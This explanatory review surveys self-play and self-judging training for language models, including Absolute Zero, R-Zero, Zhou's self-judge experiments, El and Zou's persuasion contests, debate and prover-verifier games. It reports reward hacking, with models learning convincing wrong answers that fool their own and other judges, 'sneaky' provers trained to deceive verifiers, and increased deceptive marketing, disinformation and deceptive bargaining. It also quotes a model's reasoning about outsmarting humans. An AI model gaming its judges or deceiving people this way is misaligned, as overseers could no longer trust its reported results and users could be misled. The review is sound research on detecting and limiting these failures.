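The paper's main claim is that Absolute Zero, when trained from a coding model, beats the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from ordinary Qwen2.5, and its human problems worked better than self-set exercises when both were used to train that model. Absolute Zero did better than all three of the tested models that started from the coding model and used human exercises, the best of which scored 44.3.

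Absolute Zero's exercises were all about code, yet maths scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points, compared with an average of 0.65 for models trained on human-written coding exercises. Larger coding models improved more overall. Those with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively.

A version trained from Llama 3.1 gained only 3.2 points and sometimes wrote disturbing passages in its reasoning. In one, it said the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that the method still needs human oversight. A few such passages aren't enough to tell whether the training caused them or the original model would occasionally have written them too. They also aren't evidence that the model would act on such an aim. But the code executor checks only the answer, so the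 model loses no reward for writing them.

### Marking by vote or by the rules of a game

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them, and trains each in turn while the other stays fixed. It does not use a code executor. Instead, the Solver answers every question several times, and its most common answer is treated as correct.

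Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, give the formula for the Challenger's reward. If a share *s* of the attempts agree on the most common answer, the Challenger earns the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*, minus a penalty for questions with similar wording. The table compares this reward, before the penalty, with Absolute Zero's for eight attempts:

| Number of attempts | Absolute Zero, if this many are correct | R-Zero, if this many agree |
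|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Checking whether attempts agree is a weaker test than checking whether they are correct. If six of ten attempts give the same wrong answer and the other four are right, the wrong answer is treated as correct, and training makes the right one less likely. The Challenger also gets the highest reward when about half the attempts agree, and the vote is less reliable on those questions than on ones with near-unanimous answers.

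Even so, the method worked at first. Huang and colleagues report that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights gained 6.49 points on maths tests and 7.54 on general reasoning. They also report that the version with 8 billion weights gained 3.81 points on general tests after three rounds.

SPIRAL, another method from 2025, uses zero-sum games instead of exercises. A language model plays against itself over several turns, and the rules of the game determine the winner and therefore the reward. This reward measures only skill at the game, so any improvement in maths has to transfer from the games.

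Li and colleagues compared the three methods on the smaller Qwen3 model. Its average on seven maths tests was 42.6 before training, 46.4 with Absolute Zero, 47.0 with SPIRAL and 49.1 with R-Zero. R-Zero had an advantage on these tests because it practised on maths questions. When the average also included general reasoning tests, the three methods were about one point apart. Over three rounds, R-Zero therefore did at least as well as the methods with outside markers, even though its marking was less reliable.

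### Why the loops stall

R-Zero's gains shrank with further training. As the Challenger wrote harder questions, the Solver's votes became less accurate. VentureBeat reports that the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third, judged against a stronger language model's answers. When Li and colleagues continued the training to five rounds, the smaller model's maths average fell back to 42.9, almost where it had started. The larger model declined much less, from 54.7 to 53.1, and stayed above its original 49.2.

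Li and colleagues attribute the decline to repeated questions. R-Zero penalises similar wording within one batch, but doesn't compare new questions with those from earlier rounds. It also misses questions that need the same method but use different words. For example, one generated question asks how many ways there are to paint ten houses in a row with three colours so that neighbours differ, and the answer is 3 × 2⁹ = 1,536. In another, a mayor has ten colours for twenty numbered houses, and neighbours must again differ, so the answer is 10 × 9¹⁹. A solver that can already answer the first question learns little from the second.

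The second question is also badly worded. It asks for a "unique" colour for each house, which is impossible with twenty houses and ten colours. The model's answers might differ because the question is ambiguous rather than difficult, and R-Zero's reward can't distinguish the two cases.

To measure repetition, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. In R-Zero, the share it classed as duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Both figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o was told to count questions as duplicates if they used the same technique, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The pool of earlier questions also grows each round, which makes a match more likely.

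R-Diverse translates each question into a short program that would solve it, then penalises questions whose programs resemble others from the same round or any earlier one. The Solver also trains on some old questions. The share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%, and the smaller model's maths average kept rising for five rounds, to 52.6. Without the part of the method that stores earlier questions, the final score was 49.6.

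The steady rise in the average is less reliable than it looks. Nearly two thirds of the gain came in the first round. The fourth round added about one point, but only because the score on one competition exam jumped from 6% to 16%. The average score on the other six tests fell slightly. The same model's score on the competition exam had dropped from 12% to 2% in the second round.

Self-training also stalled in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). A model's maths average rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, after which further rounds helped little or did harm. Yu, Mou and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors in the labels. But *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies self-training to models that also process images, reports that accuracy was still rising after five rounds. Designers can't yet predict how many rounds will help.

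Training the proposer may matter less than the idea of self-play suggests. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, Absolute Zero's overall score fell just 1.4 points, to 45.4. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) keep the proposer fixed, use the solver's results to select and vary its questions, and report results competitive with R-Zero's in less than half the training time. Much of the benefit may therefore come from finding exercises of the right difficulty, which doesn't require a proposer that learns.

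### A model that judges its own answers

A model can also judge whether each of its answers is correct, instead of taking a vote. Zhou (2026) tested the effect of training a model on such judgements in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. In each round, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths problems and judged them without an answer key. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

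Zhou added a hidden check that compared the model's final answers with the answer key on 1,319 separate test problems. Neither the judge nor the training process used the key, so the model could not adapt to the check. Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94 after two rounds of training, while true accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20.

The wrong answers had become more convincing. Those the judge accepted after training were tidy but contained arithmetic mistakes, and they were shorter on average than before, so they hadn't been padded. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the key instead of answers the judge accepted. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy hardly changed, so training on the judge's verdicts had inflated the pass rate.

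A similar effect can occur without training. In another experiment, a small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. Choosing the program it judged best, instead of a random one, widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points. The share of chosen programs that passed the real tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

### How large the gap can get

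Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is

*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Subtracting the true accuracy *a* gives the gap:

(1 − *a*)*f* − *am*

Since *f* can't exceed 1 and *am* can't be negative, the gap is at most 1 − *a*. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 190 of those and 720 of the 800 wrong ones. The pass rate is then 91%, which is 71 percentage points above the true rate of 20%. If the judge accepted every answer, the pass rate would be 80 points too high.

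If *a* is the accuracy at the time of the test, the limit is simple arithmetic and no experiment could contradict it. Zhou turns it into a forecast by using the accuracy before training, on the assumption that training won't reduce it. The table compares this forecast with the gap after training:

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
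| 8 billion weights, maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4 billion weights, maths, reasoning allowed | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion weights, factual questions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

In the main experiment, Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode and restricted its answers to a short fixed format to keep accuracy low. With normal reasoning, the gap on school maths was only about 0.09 to 0.13. But in the third row, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to accept.

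The large gap therefore suggests a risk on tasks that a model usually fails, and a model can fail often even when its reasoning isn't suppressed. On the coding problems, the small model reasoned normally and got 30% right, but its self-judged pass rate was already 0.28 too high before any selection or training.

### Why other judges accept the same mistakes

Zhou also had other models judge the trained model's answers, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. None of them had taken part in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each accepted in one run:

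| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| The model itself, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | 44% | 55% |

Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose each of three judges accepts 90% of convincing wrong answers and 10% of clumsy ones, and that half the wrong answers are convincing. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. All three would accept ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5% of them, compared with 0.5³ = 12.5% if their mistakes were unrelated. If training made every wrong answer convincing, all three would accept 73%.

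The judges in the experiment shared a weakness, but a smaller one than in this example. The panel accepted 55% of wrong answers, and would have accepted about 47% if the judges' mistakes had been unrelated. Most of the panel's failure came from each judge being too lenient on its own.

Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Adding judges doesn't provide an independent check if the same kind of answer fools them all.

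### Answering before judging

The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to solve the problem itself and to reject the model's answer if unsure. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer first, and accepted the model's answer only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the model's answer throughout.

A judge that solves problems independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems when it couldn't see the model's answer, which gives a limit of 7%. The false acceptance rate of 71.9% is about ten times that, so the judge evidently wasn't solving the problems independently when it was merely told to.

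The improvement may come partly from giving the judge more room to work, rather than from having it answer first. The model got only about 20% of the problems right in the restricted format, but 97% of the answers it wrote as a judge were right. In a later experiment with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), while a judge that solved the problem without seeing the answer could reason and write up to 2,048.

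Having the judge solve each problem independently before marking the answer also worked as a training reward. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflation but didn't make the model noticeably more accurate. The method also needs a judge that can solve the problems. On the coding task, writing a solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion weights, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion.

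The Gemma experiment also tested how predictable the results were from run to run. Training on the model's own verdicts inflated the pass rate in three of five runs, but accuracy didn't change significantly in any of the five. In the three inflated runs, the pass rate was 81% to 86%, while only about a quarter of the answers were right. A designer who ran the training once might see no problem, and one who relied on the pass rate alone might mistake the inflation for progress.

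### What an external marker leaves unchecked

A code executor runs the program and compares outputs, so an answer gets no credit for looking plausible. For programs that behave consistently, this prevents the kind of inflation Zhou found. But the executor doesn't stop the proposer from setting the same kind of exercise repeatedly, and it doesn't check the reasoning that led to an answer. In Absolute Zero's induction exercises, the solver's program only has to work on the examples tested, so it could pass and still fail on other inputs. The executor also doesn't check the proposer's description of the task.

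Better marking also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep improving. In Absolute Zero, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters kept improving on code exercises after 200 training steps, but the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off.

Many tasks, such as writing essays or developing scientific ideas, have no such marker. Yu and colleagues surveyed studies of self-play in language models and found that most concern areas such as maths and code, where answers can be verified. Yu and colleagues tested language models as judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. GPT-5.1 preferred the right answer in 54% of cases, or 75% when given a written list of criteria.

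Other researchers have two models debate in front of a separate judge. Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could commit to criteria or executable tests before using the answer, but hasn't tested this.

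## Language models trained to win over an audience or a judge

When no answer key exists, developers can train a language model to win the approval of an audience or a judge. The model can do this by being right, but also by exaggerating or inventing facts. The effect of competition seems to vary between experiments. In simulated markets and elections, models trained to win customers and voters often made more unsupported claims. In debates, models trained to beat an opponent helped the judge find the right answer.

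### Three contests for approval

In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), El and Zou trained two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion weights. In a sales contest, the models wrote pitches from product descriptions; in an election, campaign statements from candidates' biographies; and on social media, posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to write persuasive text that stayed faithful to the source.

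Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the audience. It took on one character at a time, compared two texts, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like. Some characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, had short biographies. Characters in a second audience were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area.

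El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the texts that the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what audience members thought of the texts.

GPT-4o measured dishonesty by answering a yes-or-no question about each text. For sales, the question was whether the pitch involved conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. For elections and social media, "disinformation" meant any number that the source didn't contain. This definition catches a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it misses false claims without numbers and wrongly flags true figures from elsewhere. Other questions covered populist language and encouragement of unsafe acts.

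### What the percentages measure

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. The two figures in each pair use different scales. The first is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored against the original model, so "6.3%" means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch about 56 times in 100. The second is the relative change in the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged, and that share was often small to begin with.

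The table gives the results for text feedback and the audience with biographies:

| Contest | Model | Points above 50% | Flagged before training | Flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, deceptive marketing | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% | +40% |
| Sales, deceptive marketing | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% | +27% |
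| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% |

In the abstract, only the two social media figures come from the same model and training method. The 6.3-point gain in sales came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%, not the 14.0% in the abstract. The 22.3% rise in election disinformation came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points of vote share.

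A reader commenting on *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a Language Log post about the paper, complained of "spurious precision". The complaint is fair for the sales results. In three runs, the original Llama model's outputs were flagged at rates of 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54%. After training with text feedback, the rates were 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54%, so most of the 14% increase comes from one unusually low run before training. The evidence for Qwen's increase on social media is much stronger, with rates of 1.6% to 1.8% before training and 4.7% to 4.9% after.

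The results also depended on the audience. With the second audience, election disinformation didn't change on average, and social media disinformation fell in three of the four combinations of model and method. The most consistent result was an increase in populist language, which rose by 6% to 25% in all eight combinations of model, method and audience. A designer could have predicted that the models would become more persuasive, but not which kind of dishonesty would increase.

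El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on 38 people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 choices. Training therefore made the pitches more persuasive to people too, although the survey didn't test whether participants noticed false claims.

### Was competition the cause?

Language Log traces the paper's title to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which "Moloch" stands for races to the bottom that nobody wants. El and Zou likewise blame competitive pressure for the changes they found. But their experiments include no control group trained for the same amount on audience ratings of individual texts, so we can't tell whether competition caused the changes or whether any training on approval would have done the same.

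Other experiments suggest that a model can learn to win a judge's approval with wrong answers even when it has no rival. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a maths model only for getting high scores from a verifier, a separate model that judges solutions. The maths model learned to get high scores while fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. Models that judge their own answers can also learn to write convincing mistakes.

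Competition might still make matters worse, for example if honest sellers lose customers and copy their dishonest rivals. El and Zou's experiments don't include sellers that retrain in response to each other, so they don't test this.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It trained language models to bargain by text, with each side lacking some information. Training either side alone for its own gain made that side bargain better and less honestly, although nothing in the reward favoured deception. The drop in honesty therefore didn't require a learning opponent. Training both sides together through self-play also reduced their combined benefit.

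Models may also be deceptive before any competitive training. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding against each other had a deception rate above 84% without being told they could deceive. Giving GPT-5 explicit permission made its bids more deceptive but no more successful. A researcher who tested only trained agents could therefore blame the training for deception that was already present.

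### Debates about a hidden story

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models more capable than their judges. Two copies of a model defend different answers, and a judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that a judge who couldn't find an error alone could recognise it once the opposing copy pointed it out.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested this with questions about short stories. The debaters, copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, could read the story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, and a program checked those quotations against the text. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended a plausible wrong one. Each gave an opening speech, read the opponent's, and then gave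 a second speech.

During training, the program generated two versions of a speech, continued the debate from each, and recorded the judge's average final confidence in the speaker's side. If these confidences were *r*₁ and *r*₂, training moved the model towards preferring the first speech with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

For confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, this is about 80%. A standard version of the method would record only which speech was better, not by how much. The reward never used the correct answer.

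The trained debater won 67% of its debates against versions from other stages of training, while the version from before self-play won 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. This shows that debates became more useful to the judge, but it doesn't show that the debaters became more honest, because one copy still had to defend a wrong answer in each debate.

For comparison, the researchers trained a lone persuader to convince the judge of an assigned answer, which was right half the time. It became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. The next table shows the judge's average accuracy across all stages of training:

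| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One persuader | 68% |
| A persuader for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A persuader for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for seven of the nine points between the first and last rows, even though the persuaders never saw each other's arguments. One-round debates, in which neither debater could reply, were as useful to the judge as two-round ones. Arnesen and colleagues therefore found little evidence that rebuttals mattered.

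Having an opponent seemed to affect what the models learned. The debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story after training as before, while the lone persuader quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant. The correlation between win rates with this judge and win rates with a different judge, GPT-4o, was 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the persuaders, which suggests that some of the persuaders' methods worked mainly on the judge they had trained with.

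### Training a verifier on convincing mistakes

In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the judge stayed fixed. Kirchner and colleagues trained the judge as well, using school maths problems with known answers. Each round had three steps:

1. A small verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions under one of two instructions. As a "helpful" prover it earned rewards for solutions that were correct and convincing, and as a "sneaky" one for solutions that were wrong and convincing.
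3. The new solutions joined the training examples for the next round's verifier, which started again from its original weights.

When the verifier scored a solution above average, the prover gained the excess if the answer suited its role and lost the same amount if it didn't. For example, if a correct solution scored 0.5 above average, the helpful prover gained 0.5 points and the sneaky prover lost 0.5. Either prover lost one point for any solution that scored below average.

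The researchers wanted the verifier to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject every wrong solution from a comparable prover (soundness). They proved that an idealised version of the game has an equilibrium exactly when both properties hold perfectly. The proof allows any possible prover and doesn't show that training neural networks will reach this equilibrium.

In practice, the verifiers became harder to fool, and new sneaky provers generally needed more training to succeed against later ones. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computation, new sneaky provers failed to fool it after the first round, within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Verifiers as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover of similar ability could anticipate their mistakes more easily.

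The training also helped human contractors, who had 45 seconds to check each solution. When the researchers rewarded a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors made more mistakes. After training with the verifier, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. But they were less accurate than those of the prover rewarded only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

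The sneaky prover may not fully explain why the verifier became stronger. When the researchers trained provers only to win the verifier's approval, but kept retraining the verifier on the provers' correct and incorrect solutions, the verifier also became harder to fool in most cases. They found no sign that these solutions became easier for people to check, though the test with people had design flaws. Both training methods relied on an answer key, which isn't available for the tasks where such supervision would be most useful.

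### Training a critic with a fixed judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve hard maths problems without an answer key. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the answers. In the debate version, the solver model also acted as a critic and wrote an objection for the judge to read. The judge voted eight times. If it accepted the solution in six of those votes, for example, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

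Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its true accuracy fell, again with no rival. With a critic, the judge remained a better guide to correctness, and accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between the other two.

Keeping accuracy high for longer matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. But Kenton and colleagues also used a quarter of the learning rate for debate and gave the solver only about half of each training batch. Accuracy may therefore have declined later partly because training was slower, although slower training alone wouldn't explain the higher peak.

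The critic also needed restrictions. In early runs without a word limit, its objections became much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for careful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think a trained critic will normally learn to exploit the judge unless designers take such measures. They also cite 2026 work by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

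### When the judge can check an objection

A simple calculation shows why it matters both that rivals expose false claims and that customers check the rivals' objections. Suppose an honest sales pitch wins 50% of the time. Adding a false claim raises this to 56% if nobody challenges it, but lowers it to 30% if a rival exposes it and the customer believes the rival. The false claim therefore helps only if the chance of exposure is below 6/26, or about 23%. If customers believe baseless objections just as readily, an honest pitch also loses 26 points when a rival attacks it, so the false claim keeps its six-point advantage however often rivals object.

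*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this with untrained critics, which could agree or disagree with a proposed solution to a coding or logic problem. The weaker judge could see the whole problem, unlike the judge of the short stories. The study compared debate with letting the solver argue for its own answer unopposed, and scored how well the judge identified both right and wrong answers.

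Debate raised this score by about 14 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, although in one of them a simpler prompt halved the gain. It made no clear difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking after the critic responded. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

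Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting right ones noticeably more often. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, as in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment.

Human judges may make better use of objections than weaker AI models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference and proposes using several judges. It cites work suggesting that a varied jury could reduce the risk of a dishonest debater exploiting one judge's systematic errors. That depends on the judges making different mistakes, but the three models on Zhou's panel often made the same ones.

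Researchers could use El and Zou's sales contest to test the effect of exposure by a rival. One group of models would compete as before. In another, each seller would read the rival's pitch and earn a reward for identifying claims that the product description doesn't support. The customers would also need to see the description to tell sound objections from baseless ones.
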